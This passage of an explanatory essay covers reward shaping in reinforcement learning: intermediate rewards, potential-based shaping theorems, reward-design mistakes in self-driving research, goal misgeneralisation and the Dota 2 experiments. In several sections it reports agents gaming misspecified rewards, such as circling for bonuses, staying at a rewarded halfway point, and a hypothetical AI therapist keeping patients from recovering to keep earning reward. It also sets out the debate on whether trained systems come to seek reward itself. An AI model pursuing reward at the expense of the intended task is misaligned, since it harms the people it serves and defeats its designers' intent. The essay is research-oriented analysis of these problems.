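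Popov and colleagues solved the problem with more intermediate rewards. When they rewarded only grasping and stacking, the arm learned to grasp, but very slowly. Adding a reward for reaching made it learn to grasp much faster, but it still didn't learn to stack. It learned the full task only when they also rewarded it for bringing the fingers closer to the first brick and then for carrying that brick closer to the second. The reward for carrying rose from 0.25 to 0.5, so the arm got more reward by moving on from a simple grasp.

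They also avoided the intermediate rewards altogether by starting each attempt at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, sometimes with the brick nearly in place. With a reward only for stacked bricks, every training run produced a reliable policy within a million time steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. This method leaves the reward undistorted, but it requires a person or program that can already reach most of the stages.

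### Treating a means as an end

Marklund and colleagues show that even a tiny intermediate reward can ruin the result. In their example, an agent moves between a start, a halfway point and a goal. When it tries to move on from the start, it succeeds with a small probability ε on each step. From the halfway point it can move to the goal or stay where it is, and from the goal it always returns to the start. The true reward is 0 at the start, −1 at the halfway point and a large number M at the goal. The agent should earn as much as possible per step over an unlimited time.

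Let M be 20 and ε be 1/50. Under the best policy, the agent spends an average of 50 steps at the start, then one at the halfway point and one at the goal. Each round takes 52 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.37 per step. The worst policy is to stay at the halfway point, which earns −1 per step.

Suppose a designer replaces the penalty at the halfway point with a reward of 0.4. A round then earns 20.4 in 52 steps, or about 0.392 per step, while staying halfway earns 0.4 per step. The agent stays halfway forever, although the reward there is only 2% of the reward at the goal.

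Marklund and colleagues study a more natural mistake, in which the designer confuses a place's reward with its value. The value V of a place is the true reward an agent can expect to collect from there on, compared with its long-run average. The halfway point has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one step away. Its value is about 18.3 higher than the start's, which is 20 − 1 minus the agent's average reward of 0.37 per step over two steps.

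They suppose that the agent learns from a mixture of the two:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

Here r is the true reward, r̂ is the reward the agent receives, and β is the degree of mixing, from just above 0 to 1. Their definition also allows rescaling r̂ or adding a constant to it, since neither affects which policy is best in this setting. With the numbers above, the mixture works out as follows:

| | True reward | 5% value | 10% value | Value only |
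|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway point | −1 | −0.04 | 0.93 | 18.27 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.98 | 19.96 | 19.63 |
| Average per step if the agent keeps going round | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Average per step if it stays halfway | −1 | −0.04 | 0.93 | 18.27 |

A 5% mixture does no harm, but a 10% mixture produces the worst possible behaviour. The threshold is a little over 7%. It falls to about a quarter of 1% if the goal is worth 2,000 and the chance of leaving the start is 1 in 500. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, however small the mixture, the agent ends up stuck halfway if the goal's value (M) is large enough and the chance of leaving the start (ε) is small enough.

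They identify two properties that make an environment this sensitive:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

If the agent could leave the start on every attempt, a round would take only three steps, and staying at the halfway point would be better only if the reward there exceeded 10, half the reward at the goal.

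The theorem applies only to this small example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general version for later work and say that their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real tasks. They still expect the same problem in a broad range of more complex environments. A task that ends on success is an extreme case of the first property, since the agent can't return to the goal at all.

### How the mistake gets into learned rewards

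Designers often mix reward and value on purpose when they shape a reward, but a program that learns a reward from people's choices can mix them by accident. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell the difference might keep cooking her vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

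A common way to learn a reward function is to have people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour and fit the function to their choices, assuming that they prefer the clip with more reward. But a person may well prefer a clip because it ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the value of the final state to the rewards in the clip.

They then prove that if the clips show single moves from the same state, and there are enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant, as in the last column of the table. An agent that learns from this reward stays at the halfway point even if the reward for reaching the goal is only slightly larger than the penalty for getting there. With ε at 1/50, any M above about 1.02 is enough to cause this. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

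In a 2018 study by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, agents learned to play Atari games using a reward function fitted to human feedback. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, and the game gives no further reward once the level is complete. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video shows the learned reward rising as it climbs, which is consistent with the agent treating a useful position as an end in itself. This is only one game, though, and the video can't rule out other errors in the learned reward.

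Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. In one common treatment, the patient resists a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. An AI rewarded each time the patient resists briefly could keep assigning brief attempts, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop. Marklund and colleagues accept that a well-meaning company would notice and correct this, but warn that the next version might get stuck on a different intermediate goal.

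### How people design rewards in practice

Knox, Alessandro Allievi and colleagues looked for such mistakes in published research on self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and worked out the complete reward function in ten of them, often by writing to the researchers for missing details. For nine of those reward functions, they could compare the score of a car that drives well but crashes halfway with the score of a car that stays parked. The car that crashes scores higher in seven of the nine.

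The cause is usually a reward for progress. If a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 for crashing on the fifth, it ends with 3, while a parked car ends with 0. In one of the seven, a car earns 1 per time step at 80 km/h and loses 10 for a collision, so the rewards from eleven steps at that speed outweigh the penalty for a collision.

This check compares reward functions, not the behaviour of cars trained with them. If a safe trip to the destination earns the most reward, a perfect learner will still choose it. The error matters for a learner that can't yet drive safely, because it earns more reward by driving and crashing than by waiting.

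Thirteen of the 19 papers used reward shaping. Knox and his co-authors studied eight of these in full and found that none separated the shaping rewards from the true reward or used a recognised method for keeping shaping harmless. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and one mentioned that it could do harm.

Designers rarely derive such rewards from a theory. They write one, train an agent, look at its behaviour, change the reward and try again. All eight driving teams that described their process to Knox and his colleagues worked this way. In a separate survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward this way.

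In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Serena Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied an agent in a small grid with food in one place and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The researchers first compared many reward functions under different learning conditions, such as algorithms and settings. A reward function's rank under one set of conditions hardly predicted its rank under another.

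They then asked reinforcement learning experts to write rewards for the task. Knox reports three results:

- 68% overfitted their reward to the conditions in which they tested it. One participant tried a reward that scored 138,092 on average with a particular algorithm, but finally chose one that scored 1,031 with the same algorithm.
- 53% wrote a reward whose optimal policy did badly when the food was 15 steps from the water, a harder layout than one with 5 steps between them.
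- 83% chose rewards by ranking the states from best to worst, without working out how the rewards would add up over time.

One participant set the reward at 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranks the four states reasonably, but an agent can drink, stay beside the water and receive 0.3 on every step until it is thirsty again, without ever eating. The farther away the food is, the more reward this yields compared with fetching it. This is the same mistake as rewarding an agent for being at the halfway point.

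The grid is a toy problem, and people may take more care with a reward for a real robot. But the driving papers suggest that they often still don't check how the rewards add up. Knox recommends first writing an aligned reward without shaping, then adding shaping as a separate function and plotting both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the agent is learning to collect the bonuses at the expense of the task.

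### When a different reward is the right one

The standard textbooks advise against rewarding the means to a goal at all. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that rewards should tell an agent what to achieve, and that designers should put knowledge about how to achieve it elsewhere, such as in the agent's starting policy. This advice works best for agents that can find their own way to the goal, which many can't.

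Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto took a different view in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They separated the designer's measure of success, which they called fitness, from the reward that the agent learns from. The designer should choose whichever reward produces the most fitness over the agent's lifetime:

R* = the reward R that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the full history of an agent that learns from R, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over the environments the agent might face. Finding R*, which need not equal F, is called the optimal reward problem.

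Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced the food-and-water task that Booth and colleagues later used. Fitness depended only on hunger, but the reward functions that produced the highest fitness also rewarded not being thirsty. Marklund and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that evolved reward functions often include means as well as ends because that speeds up learning. Biologists use the same idea to explain why desires for food and play seem to be inborn even though they are only indirectly related to reproduction.

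Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis developed the argument in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (2010). An agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan can do no better than to use the designer's goal as its reward. A different reward can help a limited agent, such as one that can plan only a few steps ahead.

In the example with three places, the same intermediate reward helps one agent and harms another. Under the true reward, an agent that looks only one step ahead stays at the start forever and earns nothing, because trying to leave can only take it to the halfway point, where the reward is −1. If that reward is changed to 1, the agent leaves the start to get it, then sees the goal, worth 20, one step away and moves on. It keeps going round and earns 0.37 per step in true reward, the best possible result. With the same change, an agent that plans over an unlimited time stays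 at the halfway point.

So on the same task, this intermediate reward can help or ruin the result, depending on the learner. This also helps explain Booth and colleagues' finding that rankings of rewards change with the learning conditions. A reward tuned by trial and error partly makes up for the weaknesses of the agent used in testing. If a better agent later learns from it, that correction may distort what the agent learns.

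The optimal reward approach also has a practical drawback, because the designer has to measure true fitness over many lifetimes of learning for each candidate reward. The participants in Booth and colleagues' study were trying to solve the same kind of problem by hand, with a few attempts each.

### After the reward stops

An agent may give up a step or continue taking it after the designer withdraws its intermediate reward. Each time the agent repeats the step without the reward, the update rule moves Q(s, a), the estimate of the step's value, part of the way towards the value of what now follows. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no later reward, an estimate of 1 falls to about 0.12 after 20 repetitions. The estimate falls only if the agent keeps taking the step and keeps learning. Once training ends and the policy is fixed, withdrawing the reward has no effect.

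Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, can preserve a useless step even as training continues. They make an action more likely if it leads to a higher return than usual. Suppose an agent has learned to make a detour for a bonus, and the designer then removes the bonus. If the detour doesn't change the return, the updates on average make it neither more nor less likely. A small penalty for each move would make the detour lower the return, so training would discourage it.

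In evolution, copying errors can remove a function when the reward for it becomes too small, as happened in Nelson and Sanford's digital organisms. An intermediate step can survive, however, if the complete behaviour still depends on it, which is probably why many of Ostrowski and colleagues' populations kept the logic function AND.

### Do learners come to pursue reward itself?

A trained policy could be pursuing the reward, the steps that earned it, or something that happened to accompany them. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. An agent trained to eat pizza would fit this definition if it reliably chose the reward signal with no pizza over pizza with no reward signal.

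Turner argues that we shouldn't expect training to produce an agent that seeks reward for its own sake by default. In his account, a reward strengthens whatever computations in the agent led to it. If those computations recognised pizza and moved the agent towards it, the agent becomes better at getting pizza, without needing to represent the reward. He limits the claim to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world to plan.

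The main counterargument is that training favours whichever policy earns more reward, and a policy that aims for reward will earn more than one that aims for the task when the two conflict. This applies only if such conflicts occur during training and the agent understands its situation well enough to tell reward and task apart.

Part of the disagreement is about algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning methods. A clear example is a program that looks ahead and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. If it plans directly with the reward function, it can drop an intermediate step on its next move after the designer removes the reward for that step, while a policy that doesn't plan has to unlearn the step.

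Besides these arguments about how learning works, there are experiments on a narrower problem, goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game, with a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

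In another of their experiments, agents earned reward for opening chests but not for picking up keys, and each chest required one key. During training there were more chests than keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were more keys than chests, and the agents often kept collecting keys they didn't need. A policy can therefore learn to pursue a means even when the designer rewards only the end result.

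In both experiments the reward was correct, unlike in the boat and bicycle examples. The boat did what it was rewarded for, whereas the CoinRun agents missed reward they could easily have collected. This counts against the idea that training always produces a policy that pursues reward, at least for simple agents in small games. It doesn't show what the agents represented internally, since a policy that was never trained to stop collecting keys would behave the same way as one that had acquired keys as a goal.

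It is still conjecture that a much more capable system would come to seek reward for its own sake, or would keep performing a rewarded step after learning that its designers no longer wanted it. Researchers could test directly whether a rewarded step persists by training two groups of agents on the same task and giving one group extra reward for an intermediate step. They would then withdraw the extra reward, make the step useless and compare how long each group kept doing it.

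## Which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Riding in circles would have earned the bicycle no extra reward if it had lost as much for moving away from its goal as it gained for moving towards it. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) turned this idea into the best-known theorem about reward shaping.

The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which gives every state a number, usually a higher one for states that look more promising. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent then receives the extra reward

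F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the true reward leaves the optimal policies exactly as they were, whatever numbers the designer picks. They also proved that this is the only form of extra reward between states that is safe in every environment. For any other form, there is some environment in which the agent ends up with a worse policy.

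### Why the extra rewards cancel

Suppose an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its extra rewards, discounted back to the start, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way, which leaves only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T moves, the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits, the first term shrinks towards zero, so the extra rewards of an endless path add up to −Φ(s₀).

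This number depends on where the agent started but not on what it did. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

Suppose an agent moves from state A to state B and back, with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and potentials Φ(A) = 5 and Φ(B) = 8. Moving to B gives an extra reward of 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. Moving back gives 0.9 × 5 − 8 = −3.5, which is −3.15 after discounting by one step. The extra reward over the whole loop adds up to −0.95.

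By contrast, a plain bonus adds 2.2 for every move from A to B and subtracts nothing for going back. Suppose the goal is one move beyond B and has a true reward of 10.

| Return from A | True reward only | With the plain bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going to B and then to the goal | 9 | 11.2 | 4 |
| Going back and forth forever | 0 | 11.6 | −5 |

The agent gets a higher return under the plain bonus by going back and forth forever. The potential lowers both returns by 5, which is Φ(A), so going to the goal still returns 9 more than going back and forth.

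Bahrpeyma points out that a loop can earn extra reward, so the explanation people sometimes give for the theorem, that a loop earns nothing, isn't quite right. If we subtract 10 from both potentials, so that Φ(A) is −5 and Φ(B) is −2, one trip round the loop earns 0.95. The agent still has no reason to circle, because every path from A now gains the same total of 5, whether or not it circles.

The shift applies to bad policies as well as good ones. Potential-based shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies too, as Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper. This matters for the robot arm that held on to a Lego brick because it was still too clumsy to stack it. Holding the brick earns no true reward, so trying to stack it is better under the true reward, even for a clumsy arm. If the designer had rewarded grasping through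 a potential, that ranking would have stayed the same, and trying would have been better from the start.

### Why no other form is always safe

Lu and colleagues' proof of the converse, modelled on the one by Ng and colleagues, uses an environment with three states. From state 1, the agent can go straight to state 3, where the task ends, or go there through state 2. The designer has already fixed the extra rewards. Let Δ be the total discounted extra reward on the detour minus the extra reward on the direct route.

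If the extra rewards come from a potential, Δ is zero, because both routes start and end in the same place. Otherwise, Δ is nonzero for some states, and we can make the agent choose the worse route by setting the true reward to Δ/2 for the direct route and zero for the detour. When Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 in true reward, but the extra rewards favour the detour by Δ, so the agent takes the detour. When Δ is negative, the detour is better, but the agent takes the direct route.

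A bonus can change the best behaviour even when the agent can't loop back to collect it again. Suppose the direct route has a true reward of 0.5 and a detour through state 2 has a true reward of 0. The agent should take the direct route, but a bonus of 1 for reaching state 2 raises the detour's total to 1. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) likewise notes that one-time bonuses for milestones avoid endless collection but can still change which path an agent prefers.

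The converse is limited because the environment in the proof is chosen to suit the bonus. A designer who knows something about the environment may be able to use other bonuses safely. In the example with A and B, the plain bonus of 2.2 would do no harm if the goal were worth 100 instead of 10.

### Choosing the numbers

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one. The ideal choice is V*(s), the return that the best policy gets from each state. In the example, V* is 9 at A and 10 at B. With these potentials, moving from A to B gives a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and moving from B to the goal gives 10 − 10 = 0, but moving back from B to A gives 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. The right move always gives zero and the wrong one gives less, so the agent only has to compare immediate rewards. In Laud and DeJong's terms, the reward horizon has shrunk to one step.

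A designer who knew V* would already have solved the task, so designers aim for a rough estimate instead. Ng and colleagues tried two ways of making one.

Their first task was a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step cost 1, and there was no discounting. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An attempt to move closer therefore gains about 0.8 of a square on average, so they estimated the remaining cost as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8:

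Φ₀(s) = −distance(s, goal) / 0.8

With this potential, every step still carries its penalty of 1, but a step closer to the goal also earns 1.25 and a step away loses another 1.25. The experiments also used half of Φ₀, a deliberately poor estimate.

In the second task, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here the potential depended on subgoals. If the whole trip takes about t steps and the agent has completed n of the five stages, the estimate is

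Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

The 0.5 is there because the agent is, on average, halfway through its current stage. If t is 40, the potential rises from −36 to −28 at the first flag, then to −20, −12 and −4. Each flag earns a reward of 8, which the agent can't collect twice because the state records which flags it has. Ng and colleagues also tested a more finely tuned version. Klassen concludes from the experiments that thinking in terms of potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards. However, both tasks are small grids, where a good estimate is easy to write down.

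### Shaping as a head start

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a simpler description of what these rewards do. It compares two learners that keep an estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. One gets the potential-based rewards. The other gets only the true reward, but its estimates for every action in state s start higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proved that if the two have the same experiences, their estimates change by exactly the same amounts.

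The example with A and B shows why. Suppose the shaped learner starts with all its estimates at zero and moves from A to B. Its error, the gap between its old estimate and its new information, is 2.2 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 2.2. The second learner starts with estimates of 5 for every action at A and 8 for every action at B. It gets no reward for the move, so its error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, both learners raise their estimate by 0.22. The second learner's estimates at A are always 5 higher than the shaped learner's for every action.

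Both learners therefore behave identically if they choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state. The usual methods do this, whether they always take the action with the highest estimate or occasionally make a random move instead. Wiewiora proved the result for Q-learning, which updates each estimate using the best action in the next state, and says it extends to related methods. The result applies to learners that store a separate estimate for each state and action. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

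On this account, a potential is a first guess about which states are good. Experience gradually corrects the guess, so it can't change the behaviour the learner ends up with. But it does affect what the learner tries early on, and a bad guess can slow learning a lot.

A plain reward for closeness keeps the robot in the earlier example pressed against a wall, with the only door behind it. If the designer instead uses closeness as a potential, with positive numbers, the robot's estimates for places beside the wall start high and fall each time it goes there and finds nothing. Eventually its estimates favour the way to the door and the robot gets out, but perhaps later than it would have without shaping.

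Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal to reach, a learner whose starting estimates are too low may take a time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal even once. The time is only polynomial if the estimates are too high and actions have predictable results. When estimates are too high, whatever the learner tries turns out worse than expected, so it moves on to things it hasn't tried, whereas a learner with low estimates may keep repeating the first thing that turns out slightly better than expected.

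He advises setting the starting estimates instead of adding extra rewards, at least when the states can be listed. Shaping may still be useful when they can't, because a designer can calculate a potential for any state, even if the learner has no table to store it in.

### Actions, endings, changing potentials and several learners

Later researchers extended the theorem, and each extension has a condition that is easy to miss.

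A designer who wants to recommend a particular move can make the potential depend on the action as well as the state. The extra reward is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the agent's next action. The potentials cancel as before, except for −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. Suppose going left is worth 10 and going right 9, and the potentials are 5 for left and 1 for right. The shaped learner's estimates will approach 5 and 8, which makes right look better. The agent has to add the potentials back before it chooses.

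In tasks that end, the potential of the final state matters. The sum of the extra rewards along a path includes the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which shrinks little if the task ends after a few moves. Suppose an agent is one move from two exits, one with a true reward of 5 and the other with no reward. If the designer gives the worthless exit a potential of 8 and the rewarding exit a potential of 0, then with γ = 0.9 the agent gets 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 for leaving by the worthless exit and only 5 for leaving by the rewarding one. Bahrpeyma credits Marek Grześ (2017) with the standard remedy of setting the potential of every final state to zero. An episode that stops at a time limit needs similar treatment. If a program learns its potential from data, the designer has to set these zeros explicitly, because learning doesn't ensure them.

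The potential can also change during training, as Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012. The extra reward becomes

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where each potential is the one in force when the agent was in that state. The amount added on arrival must equal the amount subtracted on departure. If the agent arrives at B when its potential is 8, and the program lowers that to 6 before subtracting it, the agent keeps 2 that it should have paid back.

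This result lets a program improve its potential as it learns. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on it to keep refining a potential with the help of a model that interprets images. Bahrpeyma describes a problem that can arise when such systems store past moves and learn from them again later, as many programs do. If the program uses the updated potential for the state a move reached but the old one for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the current potential is sound at that moment, but each later revision slightly changes the learner's task.

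With several learners, there is usually no single best policy, because what is best for one depends on what the others do. The natural replacement is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Lu and colleagues proved that the equilibria stay the same if each player's extra reward comes from a potential, and that no other form ensures this in every game. But many games have more than one equilibrium, and shaping changes what the players try first, so it could still lead them to a different and perhaps worse one.

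### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Advice is often hard to express as a potential. "Move right or down" is natural advice for an agent on a grid, but it rates actions without giving each state a value. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any such advice into a potential, and used it to make the misleading bonus on their 20-by-20 grid useful.

The program learns the potential while the agent learns the task. It treats the *negative* of the advice as a reward and estimates the return that each action would get from it. Once these estimates settle, they satisfy

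Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

and rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a). The agent's extra reward is therefore the advice itself, but it has the form of a difference between potentials.

This potential depends on actions, so the agent should add it back when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent needs to add back only the potential's initial value, and can ignore even that if the program sets it to zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found that this is wrong because the shaped estimates are off by the current potential, so adding back the initial value is correct only for the agent's first move. Anna Harutyunyan, who had led the earlier work, co-wrote the correction.

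Without the correction, an agent whose potential has fully settled learns from the true reward plus the advice, which is what the method was supposed to avoid. Behboudian and colleagues confirmed the problem on a four-square grid, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Over 50 runs, the agent failed to converge on the shortest route, and more exploration didn't help. The earlier experiments had used only good advice, so the problem couldn't have shown up in them.

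When the agent added back the current potential, it found the shortest route despite the bad advice. But with good advice, it learned more slowly than an agent given no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that if the advice is always positive, the potentials are negative and keep falling. The value the agent adds back is then lower than the values that shaped its earlier rewards, which discourages the recommended moves.

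They therefore proposed to leave the reward alone. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping, the agent learns Q from the true reward only and learns Φ from the advice separately. It then chooses the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where ξ starts at 1 and falls to 0 over a set number of episodes. The advice steers the agent's early choices and then stops. This method coped with bad advice on the small grid and sped up learning with good advice on the larger one and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

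The comparison somewhat favours the method. On the small grid, the researchers faded out the advice over 5 episodes when it was bad and over 50 when it was good, because those settings worked best. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose this way. The agent will still recover from bad advice once ξ reaches zero, but how much time it loses depends on the length of the fade.

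### Curiosity without the noisy television

Designers often give agents a curiosity bonus for experiences that are new or hard to predict. An agent with this bonus can get stuck watching something like a television showing random images, because it can never predict the next image and so keeps getting the bonus.

The original theorem doesn't cover these bonuses, because they depend on what the agent has already seen as well as on where it is. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, handle them by counting the agent's whole history as part of the state. A state's value then comes partly from the agent's position, such as being close to a known goal, and partly from what the agent has learned. Searching an empty part of a maze earns no reward, but it has value because it leaves less of the maze to search. Watching random images provides plenty of information, but none of it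 helps the agent earn more reward.

A potential φ(h) can then depend on the history h, and the extra reward is γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁). In meta-learning, one program trains another to learn well across many tasks. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this form of extra reward preserves the best way of learning in that setting. Like the 1999 paper, theirs also proves that no other form guarantees this in every case.

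They tested it on a game in which an agent had ten pulls on two levers, without knowing which one paid out 10% of the time and which 90%. Untrained agents switched levers too often, so they were rewarded for pulling whichever lever had paid out first. When this reward was a plain bonus, the agent learned to stick with that lever even if it was the worse one. Using the reward as a potential instead made the agent improve faster without preventing it from reaching the best strategy.

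In ordinary reinforcement learning, a potential that depends on the history may still be high when an episode ends, and setting it to zero would make little sense, since the agent doesn't forget what it has learned. Lidayan and colleagues show that this isn't a problem if the potential never falls during training and has an upper limit. Its total rise is then limited, so the most that an agent can gain from raising it further eventually becomes smaller than any given amount. From then on, the best policy under the shaped reward is within that amount of the best policy under the true one.

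The number of different levers an agent has tried is a potential of this kind. With 100 levers, it can't rise above 100. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, losing 1 point per step until it reaches the flag. Lidayan and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding its distance from the bottom of the valley, with ten runs each:

- As a plain bonus, it helped the car to climb higher early on, but the car then learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus.
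- As an ordinary potential, it did no harm but didn't help either. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this is because the car pays back its gains whenever it rolls down, and it has to roll down to build up speed.
- When the potential was the greatest distance the car had *ever* reached (smoothed over time), the car learned to reach the flag sooner.

They suggest a similar repair for the noisy television. Part of the agent's reward would come from the best accuracy its predictions have reached so far on a fixed set of examples, and watching random images can't keep raising that accuracy.

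Bahrpeyma reviews two constructions from 2024 that keep a curiosity bonus from changing the best behaviour by subtracting the whole bonus before the episode ends. They work only in tasks with episodes, and the bonus for a step must not depend on later actions. Lidayan and colleagues object that subtracting the whole bonus treats the agent's discoveries as worthless once the episode is over.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that corrects the bonus only where it would change the ranking of actions. Suppose going left is truly worth 10 and going right 9, and a curiosity bonus adds 3 for going right. The method cuts that 3 to just under 1, so left stays ahead. According to Bahrpeyma, it kept the benefit of curiosity in the game Montezuma's Revenge, where methods that take the bonus back did no better than having no bonus. However, the correction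 needs the true values of the actions, and the program has only the learner's estimates, which may be badly wrong early in training. The proof also assumes that learning eventually settles on a stable policy.

### What the theorem covers in current practice

Many current systems revise their rewards during training, and Bahrpeyma's framework of August 2026 sorts them by what they do to the true reward. Some add a changing term to it. Others replace it, for example with a model of human preferences, or move it to different steps of the same attempt. Still others leave it alone and influence the agent's choices directly, as Behboudian and colleagues' method does. The theorem applies directly only to systems that add a term. When a learned reward replaces the true one, any guarantee about the original task needs a separate proof.

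Bahrpeyma also distinguishes rules that change from fixed rules whose input changes. In the flag task, the potential rises as the agent picks up flags, but the formula stays the same, so the 1999 theorem is sufficient. If a program rewrites the formula, the designer needs the 2012 extension and has to meet its conditions. The framework is a preprint that compares selected work and isn't a systematic survey, but the distinction is useful because designers often cite the theorem for systems that don't quite meet its conditions.

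*TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, rewards progress with a difference between potentials, but its training program applies this reward to whole attempts and rescales it within groups of attempts. *TACO* therefore presents the theorem as an argument that the approach is sound, without claiming that the guarantee holds for the whole system.

Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, not that a particular training run will find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can make learning arbitrarily slow by steering exploration away from the useful parts of the environment. A real run stops after a limited time, so a learner that would eventually have found the best policy may end with a poor one.

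Adding the same number to the potential of every non-final state shifts all the shaped returns from a given state equally, so in theory it doesn't change which policy is best. But Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it measurably improved learning with neural networks. Wiewiora's result suggests a possible reason, since a higher potential acts like more optimistic starting estimates, but his proof doesn't extend to neural networks. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tests potential-based shaping on a simulated humanoid learning to run, most earlier studies of how shaping affects learning speed used grids and other small problems.

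Potential-based shaping also cannot correct a true reward that is wrong to begin with. In the boat race, the score itself favoured circling in the lagoon, and shaping would have preserved that preference. It would also have preserved the ranking in the self-driving cars' rewards, which put a crash halfway through the trip above staying parked. Both outcomes begin in the same state, so any potential that meets the conditions would shift their returns by the same amount.

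## Do intermediate rewards help in games and robotics?

The theorem about potentials identifies extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't predict how much they speed up learning. Measuring that requires training similar learners with and without the extra rewards. OpenAI made two such comparisons in the late 2010s with agents that played the video game Dota 2. Intermediate rewards made learning much faster in both, but the agents without them still learned to play far better than the team had expected.

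### Dota 2 with and without intermediate rewards

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base. Players also kill small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps, earn gold and buy equipment. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's agent chose about 20,000 actions per game.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes a bot for a simpler one-against-one version of the game. The bot earned rewards for winning and for basic measures such as its health and its "last hits", the killing blows on creeps that bring in gold. In August 2017 it beat several leading professionals. OpenAI (2018) later reported on an agent whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. That agent learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress partly stalled midway. It reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo in chess.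 This is the level of semi-professional players, while the best bot with intermediate rewards reached 90.

The rewards account for only part of the 20-point gap, because the best bot also benefited from months of improvements. OpenAI describes just one run with the bare reward.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the test on the full game. Their usual reward covered more than twenty kinds of event, including these:

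| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying an outer tower | 2.25 |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Dying | −1 |

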